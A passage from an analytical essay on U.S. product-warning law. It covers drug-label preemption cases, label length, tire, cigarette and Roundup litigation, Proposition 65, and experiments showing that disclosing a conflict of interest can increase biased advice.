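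Wyeth also argued that juries should not second-guess an expert agency. Stevens pointed out that Congress had written an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but had never written one for prescription drugs. (Federal laws on pesticide and cigarette labels contain such clauses too.)

### Why patients can rarely sue generic makers

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Studies the Court cited found that it affects up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long. Mensing and Demahy said the generic makers had known the risk was far greater than the label indicated.

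Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can skip the clinical trials if it shows that its drug is equivalent to the brand-name one. In return, its label must match the brand's. The FDA told the Court that this duty is permanent, so a generic maker can strengthen a warning only to match a new brand-name label or to follow the agency's instructions. A generic maker also cannot send doctors letters with substantial new warnings, because the FDA counts those letters as labeling.

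State law therefore required a stronger label, but federal law barred the generic makers from writing one. The women argued that the companies could have asked the FDA to strengthen the label for everyone. Justice Thomas accepted that this might have worked eventually, but ruled that the test is what a company can do independently. JURIST's *Supreme Court holds federal law preempts in generic drug cases* (2011) quotes the dissent's objection that the companies had shown only that they *might* have been unable to comply with both laws. They had never asked the FDA for a stronger label, so it was unknown whether the agency would have agreed.

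Following Thomas's ruling, the Supreme Court overturned the judgment Bartlett had won, by five votes to four. In New Hampshire, whether a design is defective depends on the product's usefulness, whether its maker could have reduced the danger, and how good the warning was. Mutual could not redesign sulindac, which consists of a single molecule and by law must have the same active ingredient as Clinoril. That left only the warning to improve, and Mutual had no power to change it. The appeals court had reasoned that Mutual could obey both laws by no longer selling sulindac. Justice Alito rejected this because a company could avoid almost any conflict between laws by leaving the market, which would make this kind of preemption meaningless.

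| | Brand-name maker | Generic maker |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | Writes it, subject to FDA approval | Must copy the brand's |
| Adding a warning before the FDA approves it | Allowed, if there is new information | Allowed only to match the brand or follow the FDA |
| Failure-to-warn claim | Can proceed unless federal law barred the warning | Preempted |
| Design claim that turns on the warning | Left open by the Bartlett ruling | Preempted |

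The law firm Arnold & Porter (2013) predicted that brand-name companies would try to extend the Bartlett ruling to all design-defect claims over drugs. Their position differs from that of the generic manufacturer in Bartlett because they can strengthen a warning on their own.

The distinction follows from the statutes, but it makes little sense to a patient. If Mensing's pharmacist had given her the brand-name tablets, she could have sued their maker as Levine did. Most states would not let her sue the brand-name company over tablets it did not make, so she may have nobody to sue over an inadequate label. Generic makers are protected even if the label is poor, because they do not control it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives them little reason to look for new dangers, although they must still report safety problems to the FDA.

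### What a brand-name maker has to prove

Stevens did not define "clear evidence", and lower courts disagreed for ten years about what it meant. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a case brought by more than 500 people who had taken Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. They had suffered a rare kind of thigh fracture that happens with little or no force; one woman's leg gave way while she was unlocking her front door.

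Fosamax slows the body's replacement of old bone, so tiny cracks may fail to heal. Merck's scientists had worried about this in 1990 and 1991, before the drug was on sale, and the company told the FDA. The FDA approved a label that did not mention the risk. Reports of fractures then accumulated, and in 2008 Merck asked to add a reference to thigh fractures to the list of adverse reactions and a longer discussion of "stress fractures" to the precautions. The FDA accepted the first addition and rejected the second as poorly justified, but invited Merck to try again. Merck withdrew the application.

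In 2011 Merck added a full warning to the label on the FDA's orders. Merck had again proposed the term "stress fracture", and the FDA rejected it because most doctors take it to mean a minor injury. Merck still cited the FDA's earlier refusal in court as proof that the agency would have blocked any warning about thigh fractures.

Justice Breyer's majority opinion allows this defense only if the company shows that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The Court sent the case back without ruling on whether Merck had met these conditions.

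Alito agreed with the result but thought Breyer had left out an important point. Since 2007, the FDA has had a duty to start a label change when it learns of information that belongs on the label. In Alito's view, if the agency has studied a risk and done nothing, it has arguably decided that no warning is justified. Its inaction could then protect the manufacturer. Thomas took nearly the opposite position and wrote that guesses about what the FDA might have done are not law.

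Both sides claimed the ruling as a victory. *Supreme Court Sides With Merck In Unanimous Fosamax® Product Liability Decision*, by Merck's law firm Jones Day, says that manufacturers should now find it easier to persuade judges. *Supreme Court strongly reaffirms 2009 no-preemption decision in Wyeth v. Levine*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, predicts that preemption will rarely block claims against manufacturers. SCOTUSblog's *Clarity on "clear evidence" of drug pre-emption?* (2019) calls it a strategic win for manufacturers that judges will decide the question instead of juries, but finds little new about what the defense requires. Public Citizen reads Breyer's two conditions better, since a company that never took its evidence to the FDA cannot meet them.

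The conditions also give manufacturers a reason to propose more warnings. A company that takes a possible risk to the FDA with all its evidence benefits legally either way. If the agency agrees to a warning, the company has warned doctors, and if it refuses, the company can show a judge the record of the refusal.

### How long the lists have become

Jon Duke, a physician at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, and his colleagues downloaded every drug label on a federal website on 17 December 2009. They used software that they had found to be 94% accurate to extract the adverse events on each one. According to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, the researchers found 534,125 events on 5,602 labels. Counting each event once per label, the median was 49, the mean 69.8 and the maximum 525. About one label in ten (588) listed more than 150 events, and 84 listed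 more than 300. (The total works out at about 95 per label, presumably because it includes events that appear more than once on the same label.)

Labels listed more events for newer drugs and for the 200 most often dispensed drugs. Drugs for psychiatric, neurological and rheumatic conditions had the longest lists. The UCSF School of Pharmacy reports the study's medians as 43 events for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the most recent decade.

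In 2006 the FDA introduced a new label format, partly to discourage "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event". Duke's team found that labels in the new format listed more events than the others. The format may not have caused the difference, because the FDA applied it first to new and recently approved drugs, which had longer lists anyway. But the finding suggests that rearranging the label was not enough to shorten the list. FDA guidance advises companies to leave out events that were no more common with the drug than with a placebo. This advice is not binding, and the UCSF commentators wrote that nobody knew how far companies followed it.

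We cannot tell from these counts how many entries were unnecessary or why companies included them. A newer drug may have a longer list because its maker ran larger trials and recorded side effects more carefully.

The evidence that companies add entries out of fear of lawsuits comes from people who work with labels. At a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Drug Event Reporting* (2007), participants blamed long lists on the legal risk of leaving something out. Rachel Behrman of the FDA replied that companies wrongly believe its rules require them to list every possible reaction. Sidney Kahn, a drug safety consultant, blamed both liability and the lack of a framework for leaving anything out. Duke later asked the FDA to define "minor" effects so that companies could tell which ones to omit. Lawsuits probably lengthen the lists, but nobody at the workshop or in Duke's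 study measured by how much.

A plaintiff can also use a long list of warnings against the company. Bexis mentions a 2010 New Jersey case in which a patient complained that Hoffmann-La Roche had emphasized birth defects and suicide in its warnings and merely "alluded to" the bowel problems she developed. Judges more often cite the danger of overwarning as a reason to reject a claim. Also in 2010, Judge Richard Posner refused to require a warning about rashes as an early sign of serious skin reactions, because the maker would then have to describe every other rare disease and its symptoms.

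### Do doctors miss the warnings that matter?

Pharmacists at the Institute of Medicine workshop feared that they would overlook a major drug interaction among the minor and theoretical ones. The label for cisapride, a heartburn drug, filled more than 10 pages of the standard physicians' reference book in 2000 and contained more than 470 facts. Long labels can also be out of date. The workshop summary cites a study by Lasser and colleagues (2002), which found that only half of new adverse reactions reached that reference book within seven years.

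*Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* (Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee, 2018) cites reports that fewer than one in ten physicians routinely read drug labels. It also cites a review that found deficiencies in 28% of the safety letters companies send to doctors. Many doctors therefore probably miss warnings, but these figures do not show that longer lists of warnings are the cause, because a doctor who never opens the label will miss a short warning too. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019) concluded that the effect of safety label changes on prescribers, patients and injuries is "often not clear".

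Sales do respond to label changes. Higgins and colleagues used data on all drugs sold in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare demand before and after the FDA changed a drug's safety label, using other drugs to control for general trends. Demand fell by 16.9% on average within two years, with drops of 15.6% for the mildest changes and 36.3% for the most severe. Most of the lost patients switched to another drug. After accounting for this, the researchers still found a 4.7% decline, which they attribute to patients who left the market altogether. Some of those patients may have been better off with the drug, a danger the FDA cites when it warns against exaggerating risks.

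Few doctors read drug labels, yet a label can still have this effect. One explanation is that competitors tell doctors about the warnings. Higgins and colleagues cite research by Macher and Wade, who found that rival companies increase their sales visits to doctors after a drug receives the most severe kind of warning.

A new warning is therefore expensive for the manufacturer. Higgins and colleagues put the average loss in sales at $186 million over the rest of the drug's patent life. The total loss in the company's stock market value was between $569 million and $882 million, and they attribute the difference to less future innovation. These losses change the calculation in the invented example of the extra line on a label, which assumed that adding a warning costs almost nothing. A drug company has good reason to list many reactions before the drug goes on sale, when one more entry is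 unlikely to put doctors off. Once the drug is selling, the company has a strong commercial reason to resist new warnings, as Merck did at first with Fosamax. Higgins and colleagues note this incentive to delay but do not know how often companies act on it.

### The decision behind the label

A drug company must do more than disclose a drug's dangers before selling it. Since 1938 it has had to submit a new drug to the FDA first, and since 1962 it has had to prove that the drug is safe and effective for the uses on the label. The application typically reports years of clinical trials. Because every drug has risks, "safe" means that the likely benefits outweigh them. A doctor who reads that a drug can cause gangrene therefore knows that the FDA considered it worth approving despite its known risks.

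The FDA also controls how companies present the risks. Labels must have separate sections for boxed warnings about death or serious injury, situations in which nobody should use the drug, other precautions, and adverse reactions that the drug may plausibly cause. The agency can refuse speculative warnings and warnings that make a serious danger sound minor, such as Merck's proposed warning about "stress fractures", which it rejected. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order label changes, require further studies of drugs already on sale and restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply them. It can also withdraw a drug from the market.

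The FDA's oversight of drug labels has gaps. Wyeth applied to revise the Phenergan label in 1981, and the FDA approved the application in 1998. During those years they corresponded about the risk of injecting the drug into an artery, but the trial judge found no evidence that either had given more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and a drip. Lawsuits like Levine's can reveal dangers the agency overlooked, which is one reason the Supreme Court gave for allowing them.

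A drug company's warning tells doctors about the risks that remain after an outside body has judged the product acceptable. Some fields have no such approval step. The SEC requires companies to disclose their risks, but it doesn't decide whether their shares are worth buying. Ryobi did not need a federal agency to weigh the benefits of its saw against the danger before selling it. An AI developer that publishes a system card on its own initiative chooses the tests, describes the results and decides whether the model is safe enough to release, so its warning may accompany a risk that nobody outside the company has agreed to.

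A company cannot use Merck's defense if no agency has the power to forbid a stronger warning, and it cannot use Mutual's if it controls its own text. If its product goes straight to the public, it also has no doctor to receive the warning on the user's behalf. Such a company has to persuade a court that the warning itself was good enough for the people who used the product. No regulator stops it from padding the text with remote risks or understating the serious ones.

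## When does a warning on a consumer product fail to protect the seller?

No agency weighs the benefits of most tools, tires and household goods against their dangers before they are sold. If one injures someone, a state court may have to decide whether a warning was enough or whether the company should have made a safer product. The American Law Institute has given judges two opposite answers in its Restatements, which are summaries of the law.

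Under comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for anyone who follows the warning is not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* withdrew this rule. Under its comment l to section 2, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. An adequate warning is normally enough only when the seller has no reasonable way to remove the danger.

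### One tire under two rules

Roberto Martinez, who had changed about a thousand tires, was inflating a 16-inch Goodrich truck tire on a 16.5-inch wheel when the tire exploded and the wheel hit him in the head. A 16-inch tire will slip over the edge of that wheel but cannot settle into place. If the mechanic keeps pumping, the bead, a hoop of steel wire that holds the tire to the wheel, eventually snaps.

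Goodrich had warned of this danger on a brightly colored label showing a worker thrown into the air. The label told mechanics never to put the tire on a 16.5-inch wheel and never to lean over a tire while inflating it. Martinez had seen the label and was still leaning over the tire, but he did not know that the sizes were mismatched. A 16-inch tire had just come off the same wheel, and the wheel's maker had marked its size in small letters on the inner side, where dirt covered them.

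Martinez and his family sued Goodrich for design defect, and the case reached the Texas Supreme Court as *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). They did not claim that the warning was inadequate. Under comment j, that omission would have ended the case, because the tire was safe for anyone who obeyed the label.

Under comment l, the court also had to consider the tire's design. Its bead was made of parallel wires wound like tape, with a splice that tended to break. A competitor, Firestone, had described this weakness in a patent application in 1955. By about 1975, manufacturers could use computers to wind a bead from one thicker wire without the splice. Goodyear adopted this kind of bead in some truck tires in 1977, and General Tire used it in tires of Martinez's type from 1982. Goodrich introduced it in another line of truck tires in 1991, a year after making the tire that injured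 Martinez. One of Goodrich's experts testified that on a wheel of the wrong size, the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, but the new one only at 130 or more.

Goodrich had known about the problem for years. In 1976, one of the two companies that later merged to form Goodrich tested a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tire exploded at 73 pounds per square inch. The test's stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

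The jury found the tire defective and awarded $5.5 million in compensation and $11.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the compensation by five votes to four. The majority said that jurors should weigh a warning along with the other evidence, and that they could have found that this one made the tire reasonably safe. But it rejected Goodrich's argument that the label should settle the question without the jury weighing the evidence.

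### The argument for relying on warnings

Even the dissenting judges rejected comment j, since people so often ignore instructions. But Justice Nathan Hecht, writing for them, thought a good enough warning should sometimes defeat a design claim without a jury. Many useful products are dangerous in themselves but safe when people use them as directed. He cited a California ruling on a household cleaner that contained hydrofluoric acid. The court in that case said jurors must be allowed to consider the directions and warnings, or many such products would disappear from the market. Hecht added that an aerosol can is not defective merely because somebody could design one that survives a fire.

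He also argued that requiring companies to compensate people who disregard warnings is unfair, because the companies will raise their prices and careful customers will pay for the careless ones. He doubted that Goodrich was the right company to blame. A stronger bead would only have made the tire explode at a higher pressure, while the wheel's makers could have shaped it so that no 16-inch tire would fit, or stamped the size next to the valve.

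Hecht's evidence that the label worked is weaker than it looks, because the opinions do not compare injury rates for tires with and without the label. Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tires and said that 33 of them involved tires without the picture label. Hecht set the one remaining claim against "thousands" of labeled tires and more than thirty million wheels, but most of those wheels were never used with a labeled tire. If Goodrich had sold 10,000 labeled tires, the injuries in that claim and this case would amount to one per 5,000 tires, which might be higher than the rate for unlabeled tires.

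The Institute's reasons for comment l are that some users never receive the warning, some are not paying attention, and some have no strong reason to comply. Its example is a worker who slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the machinery, despite a warning in large red letters to keep his hands and feet away. The warning could not prevent his slip, but a guard might have saved his foot. At the Martinez trial, Goodrich's own engineer agreed that design matters more than warnings because people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

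Martinez's accident only partly fits that reasoning. A warning against mismatched sizes is of little use to a mechanic who doesn't know the sizes are mismatched. Following the instruction not to lean over the tire would still have protected him, and he admitted that he knew better. That is Hecht's best point, but the stronger bead would have protected mechanics even when they forgot the instruction.

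In Texas, an ignored warning can still protect a company against a claim that its instructions were inadequate. *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994), which Hecht wrote for the court, concerned such a claim against General Motors after a water truck blew a rear tire and overturned. The court reversed a judgment against the company because following the instructions General Motors did give would have prevented the accident, so the missing instruction had not caused the injury. A missing safety feature is harder to excuse this way. Ryobi, which won its case in Maryland, had built guards into its saw and the owner took them off, whereas Martinez had removed nothing from his tire.

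Comment j has also helped injured people. If a company may assume that users will read and follow its warnings, a court can presume that they would have followed a warning the company left out. The injured person then doesn't have to prove what they would have done if the company had given the warning. Texas accepts this half of the rule, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

### How cigarette makers gained from a warning

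Comments j and l apply where judges are free to decide how much a warning should count. Congress can remove that freedom by prescribing the warning's wording and barring states from requiring any other, as it did for cigarettes.

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* uses company records that were secret at the time to show how the industry reacted. According to the summary by NAQC, an organization for quit-smoking phone services, within days the companies were planning to use warning labels as a defense in future lawsuits. Their lawyers also discussed drafting a law that would stop other government agencies from requiring their own warnings.

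Cigarette companies got much of what they wanted in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The first proposed warnings named cancer, heart disease and death. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* recounts that after the industry lobbied, Congress settled on "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Companies only had to print this in small type on one side of the pack. Congress also barred state and local governments from requiring their own warnings. *Compromise or Capitulation*, an article on later tobacco legislation, describes this ban as the concession needed to pass the law and says that the labels gave the companies an important defense in court.

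Cigarette companies were already winning in court before packs carried a warning, mainly because jurors held smokers responsible for their own habit. The warning made that argument easier to make, since a company could point to the notice on every pack the smoker had opened. It is harder to say how many cases the label decided.

There is little sign that the cigarette warning changed how much people smoked. *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in 1967 that the warning had not affected consumption, and that sales had even risen in the first two months. The finding rested on a survey of consumers and health professionals, who thought the wording was too vague, and two months of sales are weak evidence. *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* reports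 that the FTC again criticized the warning in 1981, by then slightly reworded, as overexposed, outdated and abstract. Congress replaced it in 1984 with four rotating messages, one of which named lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema.

The Supreme Court decided how far the label protected the companies in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit over the lung cancer of a New Jersey smoker, Rose Cipollone. The 1965 act had only stopped states from requiring other statements about smoking and health. In 1969 Congress changed the clause to forbid any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. The Court read the newer words as covering awards of damages as well as statutes, because a company that must pay for omitting a warning is in effect required to give it. The justices disagreed about the details, but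 the result was this:

- A smoker could not claim that after 1969 the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising and promotion.
- Nor could a smoker claim that cheerful advertising had neutralized the official warning.
- Claims about the companies' failure to warn before 1969 survived.
- So did claims that a company had broken an express promise, lied about a material fact, or conspired with others to hide the dangers.

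The claims that survived became more valuable in the 1990s, when lawsuits uncovered internal documents in which tobacco companies acknowledged that nicotine was addictive. Because of the official label, the companies did not have to say more to smokers in their advertising, but they still could not legally deceive anyone.

Makers of smokeless tobacco followed a similar course twenty years later. In July 1985 Massachusetts required a label saying that snuff can be addictive and can cause mouth cancer, and by January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, a history based on the industry's documents, describes how the manufacturers then negotiated a federal warning that could override the states' wording. They preferred the federal warning because it was milder and would be the same nationwide.

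### Roundup and the missing cancer warning

Monsanto, the Bayer subsidiary that makes the weed killer Roundup, has won similar protection through a label that does not mention cancer. John Durnell of Missouri had used Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. He sued Monsanto for failing to warn him that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, might cause cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million.

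The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it. The agency reviews the safety data and approves the label, which the manufacturer must use until the EPA approves or orders a change. The EPA first registered glyphosate in 1974 and has concluded several times since 1991 that the chemical is unlikely to cause cancer, so it has never required a cancer warning. In 2015, however, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

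The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. For years, most courts that considered whether this clause blocked the Roundup suits against Monsanto let them go ahead, and in 2022 the Supreme Court left a $25 million verdict standing, as Capital Press reported in *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*. The federal government had advised the Court that states could require warnings about long-term risks such as cancer. It changed sides under a new president, and in December 2025 it asked the justices to hear Monsanto's appeal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Solicitor General Urges Review of FIFRA Preemption* (2025).

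Monsanto won *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* in the U.S. Supreme Court on 25 June 2026, by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a jury's award for a missing warning is a labeling requirement, as the Court had held in earlier cases. The EPA's approval is also a requirement, because the manufacturer must use the approved label or risk civil and criminal penalties. Durnell wanted a cancer warning on a label that the EPA had approved without one, so he was seeking a requirement beyond those in federal law. The Court had already treated the FDA's approval of medical devices the same way, under a clause with almost the same wording.

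Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that approving a particular label does not create a requirement. In her view, the relevant federal rule bans the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, including one that lacks the warnings necessary to protect health. Missouri law also requires adequate warnings, so she reasoned that the jury had enforced the same duty as federal law. She pointed out that the EPA has issued rules about warnings for acute hazards such as poisoning, but none about when a label must mention cancer.

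Kavanaugh answered that this argument compares the two laws at far too general a level and would nullify the preemption clause and the uniform labels Congress wanted. His reading of the text is stronger, particularly after the ruling on medical devices. But Jackson's view would have left a way to correct the EPA's mistakes, and the agency's record on glyphosate has flaws. A federal appeals court threw out its 2020 decision on the chemical, as Kavanaugh's opinion mentions. Kavanaugh replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that anyone can petition the agency to change a label, and that a court can review a refusal.

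Wyeth, whose drug label had no such clause to protect it, lost partly because it could have strengthened the label on its own. Kavanaugh thought Monsanto could not have added a cancer warning on its own, but he said Durnell would have lost even if Monsanto could have, because the EPA did not require one.

According to *SCOTUS – FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Tort Claims*, in The National Law Review, the ruling covers at least the risks that the EPA has evaluated, which leaves some doubt about dangers the agency never studied. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects plaintiffs to turn to other claims, such as design defect, negligent testing and fraud. Thousands of Roundup suits are pending, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026), so courts will soon have to decide which of these claims survive.

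### When a company changes the product instead

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, is a test of whether a duty to warn can also lead companies to make safer products. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone in the state to a listed chemical. The list now has about 900 substances that the state considers a cause of cancer or reproductive harm.

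A business needs no warning if it can show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, this means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed at that level for life. Each violation can cost up to $2,500 a day. Private citizens can sue to enforce the law and keep a quarter of the penalty, and their lawyers can recover fees.

A company that is unsure about the chemical exposures it causes can pay for tests or put up a warning, and the warning is usually cheaper. Californians therefore see Proposition 65 notices in parking garages, hotels and restaurants, and on a wide range of goods. People learn very little from the notices about how large the danger is, since the same sentence may cover a trace of a chemical or a substantial dose. A notice protects the business against a Proposition 65 suit but does not change its other legal duties, so an injured customer can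 still sue over a product's design.

Some companies have removed the chemical instead. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 people from businesses affected by Proposition 65, and about four in five said the law had led their companies to reformulate products. The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss their company's chemicals may work for more conscientious companies. They also have a reason to say that the law prompted a change, rather than suggest that the old product was dangerous.

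Blood and urine samples provide a second kind of evidence. In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures*, Knox and colleagues (2024) used samples from a national health survey to compare levels of chemicals before and after California listed them, and between Californians and other Americans. Levels of most of the chemicals they could track this way fell after the listing. They also fell outside California, as one would expect if manufacturers changed products nationwide instead of making a separate version for one state. The law's effect is hard to isolate because Californians and other Americans buy many of the same products, and because federal limits and public alarm reduced the use of some of the same chemicals. Companies also did not always choose a safer replacement. As exposure to bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, declined, exposure to bisphenol S, a closely related but unlisted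 chemical, increased.

Whether a company adds a warning or reformulates its product depends largely on how much the warning would cost it in lost sales. Suppose a hypothetical shampoo maker sells a million bottles a year at a profit of $1 each, and a cancer warning would reduce its sales by 5%. The warning would cost it $50,000 a year, so if using a different ingredient would cost $30,000 a year, the company will switch. A parking garage owner cannot change the exhaust from customers' cars, and few drivers will leave because of a sign that the next garage also has, so the owner puts up the sign.

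No cigarette maker could win customers by getting rid of the warning, because every brand had to carry the same words however dangerous it was. Many of those customers were also addicted. Under Proposition 65, by contrast, a manufacturer that lowers exposure to a listed chemical far enough can drop the warning while its competitors must keep theirs. That advantage disappears if nobody makes a workable substitute, or if warnings are so common that shoppers stop noticing them.

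Monsanto could not protect itself by adding a cancer warning, because the EPA had not approved one, and juries kept awarding damages for its absence. In 2021 Bayer announced that from 2023 it would replace glyphosate in the Roundup it sold to American households, "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". Household users had brought more than 90% of the claims, according to AgWeb's *Bayer to pull Glyphosate from U.S. Lawn and Garden Markets*, and about 30,000 claims were unresolved at the time. Bayer went on selling glyphosate to farmers, who had brought few of the claims. The new formulas may or may not be safer, and in the EPA's view glyphosate posed no cancer risk to remove. The threat of failure-to-warn suits had led Bayer to change the product without adding a warning, and the ruling against Durnell has now removed most of that threat.

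## Does disclosing a risk make people less careful?

A warning can change behavior even if no court ever considers it. The managers who issue it may take less care because they can expect people who know about a danger to look out for it. Readers may still trust the company too much, or stop noticing a warning they see everywhere. Regulators and investors who could have stepped in may decide that disclosure has dealt with the problem.

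Most of the experiments study the person who discloses, using advisers who gain if their clients decide badly. Moral licensing by disclosure is the idea that advisers feel freer to act on this conflict of interest once they have admitted it, because the client now knows. These advisers disclose a motive for giving bad advice, not a physical danger. The closest match among securities, drug and product warnings is a company's optimistic forecast with cautions attached.

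### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the idea with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). The figures here come from Cain's dissertation of the same title. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who acted as advisers or estimators. An estimator saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and could earn up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. An adviser examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

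Some advisers had no conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and the estimator knew this. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In about half of these cases, the estimator knew nothing about the incentive. In the rest, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explained the incentive. Every adviser also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could see how much each had exaggerated.

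| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest seem to have discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their errors grew, and their earnings fell by 21%. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically significant, but the fall in earnings is just short of the usual threshold.

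The jars were an imperfect test because participants tended to undervalue the coins, which were worth $18.16 on average, so an adviser who exaggerated often brought the estimator closer to the truth by accident. This probably explains why a hidden conflict cost estimators almost nothing. With disclosure, the average guess was nearly perfect, but individual guesses were so scattered that estimators still did worse. Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what the advisers without a conflict thought it was worth. By that measure, a hidden conflict cut estimators' earnings from $2.42 to $1.89, and disclosing it cut them further, to $1.42.

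A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge much better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested prices $51,562 above. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, yet they earned over a third less. In a later direct replication, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. The replication alone found little effect on estimators, but combined with the original results it showed that they lost money.

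Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations, which they examined further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict. Or the adviser may expect the estimator to discount the advice and exaggerate to make up for it. Because the second explanation doesn't require the adviser to feel less guilty, more exaggeration alone doesn't prove moral licensing.

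The wider research on moral licensing does not settle the matter either. It mostly concerns people who do something good and then allow themselves to behave worse. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a 2015 review that found a small average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Donnelly also cites a large replication project that repeated one classic experiment and found a smaller effect than the original, and warns that publication bias may inflate such averages because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

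### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to avoid theirs and got the opposite result.

The first experiment repeated the earlier finding with 97 pairs of people and a grid of 900 dots. Advisers knew that 409 of the dots were filled, while their clients saw only nine dots and had to estimate how many were filled. A client earned $5 for coming within 10 of the right number, and an adviser earned $10 if the client overshot by 100 or more. Advisers exaggerated by 29 dots on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Clients earned about half as much when the conflict was disclosed, though this difference could be due to chance.

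In the next experiment, advisers could turn down the conflict and instead earn $5 if their client was accurate. 63% accepted the conflict when the client would not find out, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Advisers exaggerated by an average of 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, while clients earned $0.71 and $1.73 respectively. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave purely ethical reasons, and refusing cost them money on average.

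Advisers who accepted the conflict of interest and had to disclose it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who accepted it in secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to excuse their own exaggeration when they have chosen the conflict. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure reduced acceptance because clients found out when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside a laboratory, people may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

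### Why the experiments disagree

Disclosure doesn't always backfire, even when advisers can't avoid the conflict of interest. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can gain or lose a reputation, when clients can punish them, or when a professional norm requires them to put the client first.

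In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these favorable experiments made dishonesty too easy to prove. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and clients later saw that the advice fell outside it. In another, the experimenters' system automatically punished every bad adviser once a client asked for a penalty. A doctor with a consulting contract is much harder to catch, and may sincerely believe that the company's drug is best. Cain ran the original experiments, so he has a stake in this argument, but later work by other researchers supports it.

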